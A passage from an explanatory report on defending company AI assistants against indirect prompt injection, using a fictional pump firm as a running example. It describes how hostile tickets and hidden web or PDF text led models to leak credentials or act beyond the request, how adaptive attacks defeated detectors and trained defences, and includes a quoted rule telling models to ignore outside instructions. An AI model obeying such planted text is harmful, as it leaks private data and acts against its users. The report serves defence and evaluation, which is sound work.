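share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.00095

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real, even though the detector is not especially bad. Hostile text is so rare that even a small error rate on harmless text produces far more false alarms than real ones. The assumed rarity is realistic, at least for the web. Rai cites a survey that found injections on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, which is also about one in 100,000.

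If the company blocks every flagged chunk, it loses 10,000 harmless ones a day. An answer built from ten chunks has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% chance of missing at least one, if false alarms are independent. In practice, false alarms would cluster in text that is full of commands, such as Wexley's maintenance manuals, so an engineer might get a shutdown procedure with a step missing.

Quarantine holds a chunk back until something clears it, so it amounts to blocking unless the company can release harmless chunks quickly. A second detector could do this. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, only about 100 harmless chunks a day would stay in quarantine, along with nine of the ten hostile ones. But both detectors are likely to wrongly flag the same manuals, so more harmless chunks than that would stay in quarantine.

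Having people review every alarm is impractical. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 alarms would take 83 hours to review, more than ten people could do in an eight-hour day. Reviewers would see about a thousand harmless chunks for each hostile one and would probably start clearing alarms without reading closely.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000, which is hard even to measure. If a detector makes no errors in n trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is this low would therefore take about 316,000 clean chunks without a false alarm, hundreds of times as many as either RAG study used.

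It is more practical to act on an alarm only when the assistant is about to do something that could cause harm. Suppose Wexley's assistant prepares 200 emails a day to outside addresses, each based on ten chunks. At the same 1% rate, about 19 emails would draw on a wrongly flagged chunk, few enough for an employee to check. A hostile chunk that led to an email would still trigger the check 95% of the time, but only if the attacker hadn't adapted to the detector.

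### What happened when attackers adapted

Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences, each more than half the time, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, followed with a larger test of twelve defences. Some of these defences change the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. Others train the model on attacks, add a separate detector, or rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, as DataSentinel and MELON do.

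The attackers had substantial resources. An automated search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed eight new versions of the attack at a time, and a critic model scored the results from 1 to 10. When the target was a detector, the search also received its confidence score. Other tests used reinforcement learning to train an attack model, with 32 sessions of five attempts per example. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

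The results below are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the number of tries is the median for the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Tries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
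| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. Attacks succeeded 96 to 100% of the time against three methods that train a model to resist them and against RPO, an optimised prompt meant to stop jailbreaks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against one of the training methods. DataSentinel failed every time. The attack redefined the task in ordinary language, so the detection model still repeated its key while the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

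MELON failed partly because the automated search happened to find attacks that worked only in the normal run. An attacker that knew how MELON worked could write instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising. At least one human participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

An outsider filing tickets at Wexley would have much less information, since the support form shows neither a detector's score nor the agent's tool calls. The figures are therefore a worst case. But anyone can download several of these detectors and practise against a private copy with no limit on queries.

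The results also depend on the model. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. PIGuard lowered that to 49%, although the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 72% to 54%.

### Defences and tests since then

Shi and colleagues had run their own adaptive test against PromptArmor and reported an attack success rate of only 0.34%. Their attacker generated general templates and kept the best five, whereas Nasr and colleagues tailored the attack to each scenario. The templates developed against PromptArmor also succeeded only 37% of the time against undefended agents, compared with 70% for templates developed without it. The 0.34% rate is therefore weak evidence of how PromptArmor would perform against a more persistent attacker.

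Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, later tested eight defences, including PromptArmor and PIGuard, and found that current defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. None of the eight combined high usefulness with resistance to these attacks. The attacker is a small model with four billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on 100 examples. It sees only the defended system's output, which answers the objection that earlier attackers knew too much. Strong defences block nearly all of its early attempts, so the training encourages variety and gives extra weight to the rare successes. Once trained, the model writes ten attempts for each new case.

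Other work has focused on better measurement. *PIArena* (2026) is a platform where researchers can add attacks, defences and datasets and compare them under the same conditions. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads each response and changes its approach. The attacker's first attempt succeeded 0 to 1% of the time, so a test that stopped there would have made almost any defence look sound.

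Researchers still publish new detectors without testing them against adaptive attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* lists these attacks as its most important open question and defers them to a later revision. Rai and Ahmed and colleagues also leave them to future work. Their detection rates should therefore be read as applying only to attackers who don't change their attacks to evade the detector.

### Whether a detector is worth having

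Detectors do stop people who copy an attack from the internet. In the AgentDojo results, PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success from 30% to zero and raised the median number of tries in successful searches from 13 to 46. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence. The competition partly supports this view. With one Gemini model, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. However, submissions often had a higher success rate with PromptGuard than without it, probably because participants' skill and effort varied between challenges.

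A detector can also give early warning. If it flags three tickets from one sender in a morning, Wexley can look at everything else that sender has filed. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page of its AI Exchange, recommends limiting how often each user can query a system, and calculates that an attack needing 10,000 interactions would take about a week at one per minute. At that rate, the 46 tries against PIGuard would take less than an hour. The delay helps only if someone responds to alarms quickly, and an attacker who has practised on a private copy may trigger no alarms.

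Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each cut the share of tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%, a loss few companies would accept. A company that trusts its detector may also give the assistant wider access than it otherwise would, so each attack that gets through can do more damage. A detector is worth adding when the application would be acceptably safe without it, but having one is a poor reason to connect HR files to an assistant that can email strangers.

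### Choosing and placing one

Wexley can narrow the choice with a few checks before it pays for anything.

- Decide what an alarm will do. OWASP advises matching the response to the confidence of the detection and the possible harm, from stopping the workflow to merely logging the event. A detector that only writes to a log can have a much higher false alarm rate than one that deletes text.
- Measure false alarms on the company's own documents. Protect AI's detector wrongly flagged 7% of harmless items in Rai's test and 28% in Shi and colleagues' test. Wexley could run a candidate over last year's tickets and manuals, where nearly every alarm will be false.
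- Ask the supplier for results against adaptive attacks, including the number of tries, what feedback the attacker received, and how many ordinary tasks the application still completed. A detection rate on a public list of attacks is not enough.
- Put slow or expensive checks at ingestion where possible. On Rai's hardware, nokast-secureRAG takes about 37 milliseconds per item in batches, so it could scan a million chunks in roughly ten hours. Checking a single request takes 293 to 404 milliseconds, which a user might notice. At ingestion no question exists yet, so its rate of 3.8% false alarms without the question is the relevant one.
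- Put another check just before any action that sends data out or changes a record. It should see the user's request and the exact arguments of the tool call. If a language model does the checking, it should have no tools of its own, and ordinary code should accept only "allow" or "hold" from it.
- Rescan the stored collection whenever the detector improves, because a chunk that passed in March may fail in June.
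- Choose what happens when the detector is offline. Wexley might let employees search unscanned tickets for an hour, but it should hold outgoing email until the check is running again.

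## Making the model less likely to obey retrieved text

A detector is meant to keep hostile text from reaching the model. Other defences let the text through but make the model less likely to act on it, by changing either the prompt or the model's training. Wexley could rewrite its assistant's prompt in an afternoon, but usually only the supplier can retrain a hosted model, so a buyer depends on the supplier's work and figures for defences that rely on training.

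### Warnings and markings in the prompt

The simplest change is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to ignore requests in outside content. The developer cyt0809 (2026), in *Day 10｜45 次提示注入* ("45 prompt injections"), describes adding such a sentence to a personal assistant and believing at the time that it was enough. The warning can help because models learn in training to follow their developers' instructions. But the hostile text still reaches the model and can include a claim that the warning doesn't apply.

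OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models caused harm, such as leaks or unauthorised payments, in simulated offices with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. Adding a written policy on when to stop and ask the user cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). These tests were about careless actions more than injections, but they suggest that prompt text adds little once training has taught a model the same caution.

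Developers can also put labels around outside text, but an attacker can type the same labels. cyt0809 showed this with a short program that joins the developer's instructions to a user's message, with a "[user]" label between them. Two different pairs of instructions and messages produced the same 79-character string. In one pair the user had typed the label, and in the other it was part of a sample dialogue in the developer's instructions. No model could tell the two cases apart, because the string doesn't show who wrote the label.

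Spotlighting makes the marking harder to forge. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions. Delimiting puts special marks before and after the outside text. Datamarking inserts a character between all its words, so that a line in a Wexley ticket becomes

`The^seal^leaked^after^two^weeks`

and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. Encoding converts the whole text into another notation, such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

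Datamarking and encoding should help more than delimiting because they mark every part of the text as retrieved, so an attacker can't end the marked region early by typing a closing mark. With datamarking, a developer can also change the inserted character for each request so that outsiders can't predict it. The marking has to happen after the search because it would otherwise change the embeddings.

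Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting reduced attack success from over 50% to under 2% on GPT models of the time, with little effect on the quality of answers. Encoding worked well only with the most capable models, because weaker ones made mistakes when decoding the text. However, these tests used a fixed set of attacks, and spotlighting later failed when Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks adapted to it. It still takes little effort to add and is useful against attackers who copy old examples.

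### Training a ranking of sources

Training can make a model habitually treat its sources differently, rather than relying on a prompt that instructs it to. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed such training in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which ranks the developer's system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool results. OpenAI's current order of precedence is a longer version of this ranking.

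The researchers generated two kinds of training example. In the first, the lower-ranked instructions are compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and the model learns to follow them all. For example, a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish can be split into three parts and spread over several messages. In the second, the instructions conflict, and the model learns to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. The rule for retrieved text is stricter, and the model learns to ignore any instruction it contains, whether or not it conflicts. A Wexley example would pair Priya's question and the hostile ticket with a plain summary of the seal complaint.

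The trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks much better, including some kinds not in its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. A deeper problem is that the model has to identify where a passage came from, and measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that models do this largely by how the passage sounds.

A ranking also helps only when instructions conflict. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a PDF algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that only text-extraction software could find. Claude and Codex were asked for complete worked answers, and both solved the sixth problem too, although they recognised that something about the document was odd. The hidden problem was harmless and looked like part of the assignment, so solving it broke no instruction from the user. This was a single informal experiment,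 but the same thing could happen at Wexley if a ticket asked for "a full summary, including the customer's order history". Priya never asked for the history, but including it would not contradict anything she said.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

StruQ, short for "structured queries", changes both the prompt format and the training. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) modelled it on the parameterised query. The application passes the developer's instruction and the outside data as two separate fields. A small program then joins them with reserved tokens that mark the instruction, data and response, and deletes any copy of those tokens from the data. This removes the ambiguity in cyt0809's example because an outsider can no longer insert the separator.

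Chen and colleagues fine-tuned small open models to follow the separators. They mixed ordinary training examples with attacked ones, in which the data field contains an extra instruction. Some attacks just state a new command, while others first fake a finished answer so that the command looks like the start of a new task. The correct output is always the answer to the instruction in the instruction field.

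SecAlign, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), keeps this format but also shows the model what not to do. Each training example contains an attacked input x, a good answer that does the intended task and a bad answer that obeys the injection. Training minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)) − log(π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, β is a setting that controls how far the model may drift, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 4 ≈ 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. StruQ's training rewards only the good answer. SecAlign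 also pushes the bad one down, which leaves a wider gap for an attacker to overcome.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues reported success rates under 10% for a range of attacks, some far more sophisticated than those used in training. In 2025 they released Meta SecAlign, a pair of open models that companies can run themselves, with a separate message role for untrusted data. Researchers have also tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the internal representation of every data token by 90 degrees, so that the same word is represented differently in data than in instructions.

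These designs come closest to Willison's hope of separate parameters for instructions and data, but they still rely on training the model to follow the separator. At least 96% of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on StruQ and Meta SecAlign succeeded.

Commercial suppliers now generate attacked examples automatically. OpenAI trained an attack model called GPT-Red, used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6, and keeps it separate from the models it sells. It continued this approach when training GPT-6 Astra. Automated attacks can vary far more than a fixed set written by hand, but the model may become good at resisting this attacker in particular.

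### How AgentDojo measures resistance

Researchers have tested many published defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It consists of simulated workplaces with 97 user tasks and 74 tools. In a typical banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker controls some text in the file and uses it to try to make the agent do something else, such as transfer money to another account.

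The benchmark combines every user task with every attacker's goal in the same workplace. In the original version, the figures for office work, Slack, travel and banking are

test cases = 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

A later version has more goals for office work and 949 cases in all, so results from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

After each run, ordinary code rather than a language model checks the simulated workplace to see whether the bill has been paid and whether money has reached the attacker. These checks yield the attack success rate and two measures of usefulness. Usefulness without attack is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes. Usefulness under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

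All three are necessary. An agent that refuses to read files has an attack success rate of zero, but it can't do tasks that require reading them, such as paying a bill. A weak model may also have a low attack success rate because it tries to obey the injected command and fails, in which case a more capable successor could look less secure.

AgentDojo puts the hostile text where the agent will read it, so it measures how often the agent obeys the text but not how likely a search is to retrieve it. Its standard attacks are also fixed and public. A low attack success rate on them is a minimum requirement for a model in 2026, and OpenAI has already retired two of its own injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

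### Results for current models

OpenAI's internal test of GPT-6 Astra used automated attacks from the GPT-Red programme and counted how many single queries the model withstood. An external test by the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer, and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the earlier model's failure rates as about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. Astra's failure rate for direct attacks is 0.01%.

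Anthropic's system cards split the results by setting. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reports the coding results from the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the detector Shi and colleagues tested. The benchmark plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks for data theft, ransomware and tampering.

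| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per query | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan: coding, tools, computer use | 15 per scenario | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, with safeguards | 15 per scenario | 8.5% | OpenAI |
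| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
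| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | k = 5 | 2.4% ± 2.2 | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The same | k = 5 | 4.3% ± 2.9 | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | k = 5 | 7.6% ± 3.8 | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The same | k = 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | PromptArmor |

The "k = 5" presumably means five runs of each case. PromptArmor sells products for managing AI risk, so it has an interest in showing that models fail, while the suppliers have the opposite interest.

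The failure rate clearly trends downwards within each test. On OpenAI's own attacks, Astra's rate is about one eighteenth of its predecessor's. This is its most favourable result, because the attack model that generated training examples belongs to the same programme as the test. On Gray Swan's attacks, which provide an outside check, Astra's rate is just under a third of its predecessor's. Those attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so probably nobody had adapted them to it.

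### Why the figures do not form one ranking

The table doesn't show whether Fable 5 (0.41%) is safer than Astra (8.5%), because the 0.41% comes from coding alone and the 8.5% also covers computer use, where Opus 4.6 was far weaker than in coding. In the one test that covers models from both companies, Astra does slightly better than the later Fable 5.2.

Test settings differ in what the attacker can write, which tools the agent has, how many attempts count, whether safeguards are on and what qualifies as success, and these differences can change the results considerably. OpenAI's automated injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. In another OpenAI test, the model had a browsing task and access to a message board full of improper requests, which it followed 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke the behaviour. Astra also almost always found the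 board, but it engaged with it in only 27% of runs and never followed the improper requests.

A fair comparison changes one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) does this for current models, using an adaptive method that isolates variables, developed in a study of 14 models. Eric did the same for attack techniques. He had tested several separately and decided that the results weren't comparable, so he reran ten scenarios on one summarising application with the same data and five random seeds each. A request framed as a hypothetical succeeded three times out of five, while an attack spread over three turns, which he had expected to work best, never truly succeeded. In one run, the program searching for the attacker's marker text found it quoted in the model's refusal, which a careless scorer would have counted as a breach.

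Even within one test, small differences may be due to chance. The margins of error for Astra and Fable 5.2 in FrontierBreach overlap widely, so their order could easily reverse with a new set of cases.

### What repetition does to a low rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

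If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt. At Wexley, a single hostile ticket gives the attacker 100 attempts if the search retrieves it for 100 different questions.

The formula also shows why a supplier's wording matters. If the 0.41% for Fable 5 were the share of single attempts that succeeded, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is much more resistant.

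Assuming that injection attempts are independent is convenient but often wrong. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%. This is probably because scenarios differ, and the model resists attacks in some of them almost every time. In an extreme case, a model that always failed in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest would have a 1% failure rate after one attempt and the same rate after 100.

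Repeating identical text adds little to an attacker's chance of success if the model answers the same way each time. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than early ones. Wording that works on one customer's assistant may also work on every other assistant built on the same model, at least until the supplier retrains it. The supplier therefore can't calculate long-run risk from the success rate of a single attempt, and has to measure success over several different numbers of attempts.

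### Whether a low enough rate would do

Optimists expect better models to reduce the problem to a level companies can tolerate, as they tolerate spam filters that miss some spam and employees who occasionally fall for a fraudulent email. Recent figures support this view. If strangers send Wexley 500 hostile tickets a year and each has a 0.2% chance of working, an average of one a year will succeed. If the assistant can only draft text for Priya to check, one bad draft a year is a nuisance but not a good reason to give up a useful tool.

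The opposing view is that an average means little when someone is searching for the exceptions. Willison wrote that stopping 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is a failing grade in web security. A random fault affects harmless cases as often as costly ones, but an attacker can save the wording that works for the day an HR manager is likely to ask the question. Even one success a year then means stolen salary letters, and nobody can undo the theft. Poireault reports that Fogel concludes from this that companies should move beyond prevention and limit what an injected agent can do.

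A low measured rate of successful attacks is a reasonable basis for a decision when the harm is small or reversible. It isn't for payments, deletions and confidential files, because the loss from one successful attack can outweigh years of convenience, and the rate is uncertain against new attacks. Taken literally, "no rate above zero" would also rule out human approval, since people make mistakes too. A more workable rule is that a company should never rely on the model's resistance alone to stop an outsider's text from causing an irreversible action.

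### What to ask a model supplier

A buyer should ask for results in the setting closest to its own application. Wexley's assistant reads tickets and sends email, so a score for coding tells it little. The Opus 4.6 card is a good pattern, because it separates results by setting, by number of attempts and by whether safeguards were on. A useful answer might run as follows, with every blank filled in:

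In ___ scenarios, an agent with safeguards on read outside messages and could send email. An attacker who saw the agent's replies and had 100 attempts succeeded at least once in ___% of the scenarios. The agent completed ___% of its ordinary tasks without attack and ___% under attack.

The buyer should also find out who wrote the attacks, whether the supplier trained the model on attacks from the same source, and whether the attacker could adapt to this model. A supplier that reports no successful attacks should give the number of attempts. After 200 independent failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

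The product tested has to match the product sold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards. The safeguards it mentions concern fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but the arrangement shows that a buyer can't tell from a model's name alone which protections are running. If the protections run only in the supplier's own chat product, a company using the model through the API may not get them.

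Finally, Wexley should ask for notice before the supplier replaces the model, and for new results with each version, because newer models are not always safer. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Kimi K3 and 50.0% against its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In its June card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety, even though Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark.

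## Designing the application so that a fooled model can do little harm

No supplier can promise that its model will never obey a hostile ticket, so Wexley has to decide how much such a ticket could achieve if the model did obey. The designer starts with a map that lists every source of untrusted text, every store of private data, every action the assistant can take and every exfiltration channel. The map also shows which of these can meet in one context window, because any text in that window can influence what the model does next. Before any redesign, Wexley's map looks like this:

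| | Obvious | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Support tickets and attachments | Sick notes from outside doctors, customers' emails pasted into the wiki, saved memories |
| Private data | HR files, the internal wiki | Other customers' tickets, the chat history |
| Actions | Sending email | Saving a memory |
| Exits | Email to outside addresses | Images the chat window loads, links an employee might click, internal mailing lists with outside members |

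Attackers often get data out through routes the designer didn't consider. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. The attacker hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page containing an integration guide. Gemini then collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by having a second agent open a malicious site in a browser. A designer who had listed only "send" functions as ways for data to leave would have missed the browser.

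### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. One tool can supply all three. A GitHub connector, for example, could read issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish the private data in a pull request. Wexley's assistant has all three capabilities whenever it retrieves a ticket.

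Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that the ways to send data out are usually the easiest to remove. At Wexley, customer service can't stop reading tickets and needs the wiki to answer them, but few employees would notice if the chat window stopped loading outside images.

The trifecta covers only theft. If a hostile ticket made an agent delete records, no data would need to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes this kind of damage. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

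- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

The rule is modelled on one that programmers of the Chromium browser have followed since 2019. According to Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), their code may handle untrustworthy inputs, use an unsafe programming language or run with high privilege, but it may not do all three.

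Meta illustrates its rule with an email assistant that a spam message could turn against its owner. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real mailbox. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. An agent that needs all three properties must have human approval or some other reliable check. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

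In his series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison called the rule the best practical advice available. He objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

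The reply preserves the rule but makes it harder to apply, because designers must now decide what counts as sensitive. A system is sensitive if someone relies on it, even if it contains few secrets. Suppose Wexley lets an agent close support tickets. A designer might decide that B doesn't apply because the ticket system contains few secrets, but a hostile ticket could make the agent close a genuine complaint about a dangerous pump.

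Neither rule covers the false wiki page about the W40's working pressure either, because an assistant that only answers an engineer's question cannot send data out and changes nothing. Meta excludes misinformation as a less serious outcome, which may be right for an assistant that handles a mailbox but is wrong for a pump company. The Rule of Two also counts properties within a single session, so it can fail to count an outsider's text that a saved note carries into a later session.

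### Six patterns that separate reading from acting

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can achieve this with current models, so each of their six patterns prevents the agent from doing some tasks. They support the patterns with ten worked designs but no attack tests.

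With the *action-selector* pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the result. If a Wexley employee typed "what's still open for the W40?", the model would pick the report "open tickets by product" and ordinary code would display it. Instructions hidden in a ticket can't reach the model because it never receives the ticket's text, but this also means it can't summarise tickets.

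*Plan-then-execute* lets the model read tool results only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If Priya wants a summary for her manager, the plan contains one ticket search and one email to the manager. A hostile ticket can't add a call, but it can change the content of the email. The planned calls may also be enough for an attack. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent plans only to find and move files, but an injection could still steer it into copying sensitive ones to a public drive.

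*Map-reduce* gives each document to a separate, isolated model that may return only a value of a fixed type. At Wexley, each model would read one ticket and return "seal leak", "noise" or "other", and ordinary code would count the results. Malicious instructions in a ticket could cause that ticket to be miscounted, but its author could already distort the count by inventing a complaint.

Willison proposed the *dual LLM* pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model produces a summary, ordinary code stores it under a name such as `$SUMMARY`. The privileged model can call the email function with `$SUMMARY` without seeing its contents, and the code inserts the text just before sending.

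*Code-then-execute* goes further by having the model write a complete program for the task, including any calls to quarantined models. Software then runs the program on the untrusted data.

*Context-minimization* removes text from the context window once it has served its purpose. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a price and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer. This pattern defends against hostile text in the user's own message, including text that an innocent user pasted from elsewhere.

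| Pattern | What reads untrusted text | What may act | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | No model, apart from the user's request | The model, from a fixed list | Summaries, and requests nobody foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | The model that made the plan | The same model, within the plan | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | One isolated model per document | Code, or a model that sees only checked values | Free-text findings and comparisons between documents |
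| Dual LLM | A quarantined model | A privileged model that can't see the text | Tasks in which the planner has to understand the text |
| Code-then-execute | Quarantined models that the program calls | The program | Tasks the model can't write out in advance |
| Context-minimization | The model, which loses the user's words before it answers | The model, before it loses them | Answers that respond to the user's exact wording |

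Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. Wexley could use map-reduce for its monthly count of complaints and a dual LLM for questions that need a written answer.

### How CaMeL works

In the dual LLM pattern, a hostile ticket can't determine which tool the privileged model calls, but it can influence the data passed to that tool, such as an email address that the quarantined model extracts. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) fixed this weakness by introducing Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's parts fit together.

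The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls. When the plan requires information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the reply in a variable. The privileged model never receives the contents of that variable.

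The interpreter also attaches two labels to every value. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. When the plan combines values, the result depends on all of them. If a summary draws on a ticket and a salary letter, for example,

sources(summary) = sources(ticket) ∪ sources(letter)

readers(summary) = readers(ticket) ∩ readers(letter)

where ∪ means everything in either set and ∩ means only what is in both. All staff may read the ticket but only HR staff may read the letter, so only HR staff may read the summary.

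Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Wexley's policy for email might look like this:

```
def email_policy(to, body):
    if not is_trusted(to):
        return Denied("Address came from outside text")
    if not can_read(to, body):
        return Denied("Recipient may not see this content")
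    return Allowed()
```

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to summarise complaints about W40 seals and email the summary to her manager. The privileged model writes this plan:

```
tickets = search_tickets("W40 seal failure")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these", tickets)
manager = look_up_manager(current_user)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

The interpreter runs the search, which returns the hostile ticket among others. It labels the results with the support form as their source and all staff as their readers. The quarantined model then reads the tickets, including the instructions to collect confidential material and email it to an outside address. It may try to follow them, but it has no search or email function and can only return text. That text becomes `summary`, with the same labels as the tickets.

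The policy allows the email because the manager's address comes from the staff directory, which Wexley trusts, and the manager may read anything that all staff may read. The hostile ticket couldn't add a search or a second email because the plan existed before the interpreter fetched the ticket, so at worst the manager receives a strange summary.

A different request shows why the policies are necessary. If Priya asks the assistant to answer a customer with advice from the wiki, the plan has to take the customer's address from the ticket. The policy denies the call because the address came from outside text, and would deny it anyway because customers aren't allowed to read the wiki. The assistant then has to stop or ask Priya, even though there was no attack.

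### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

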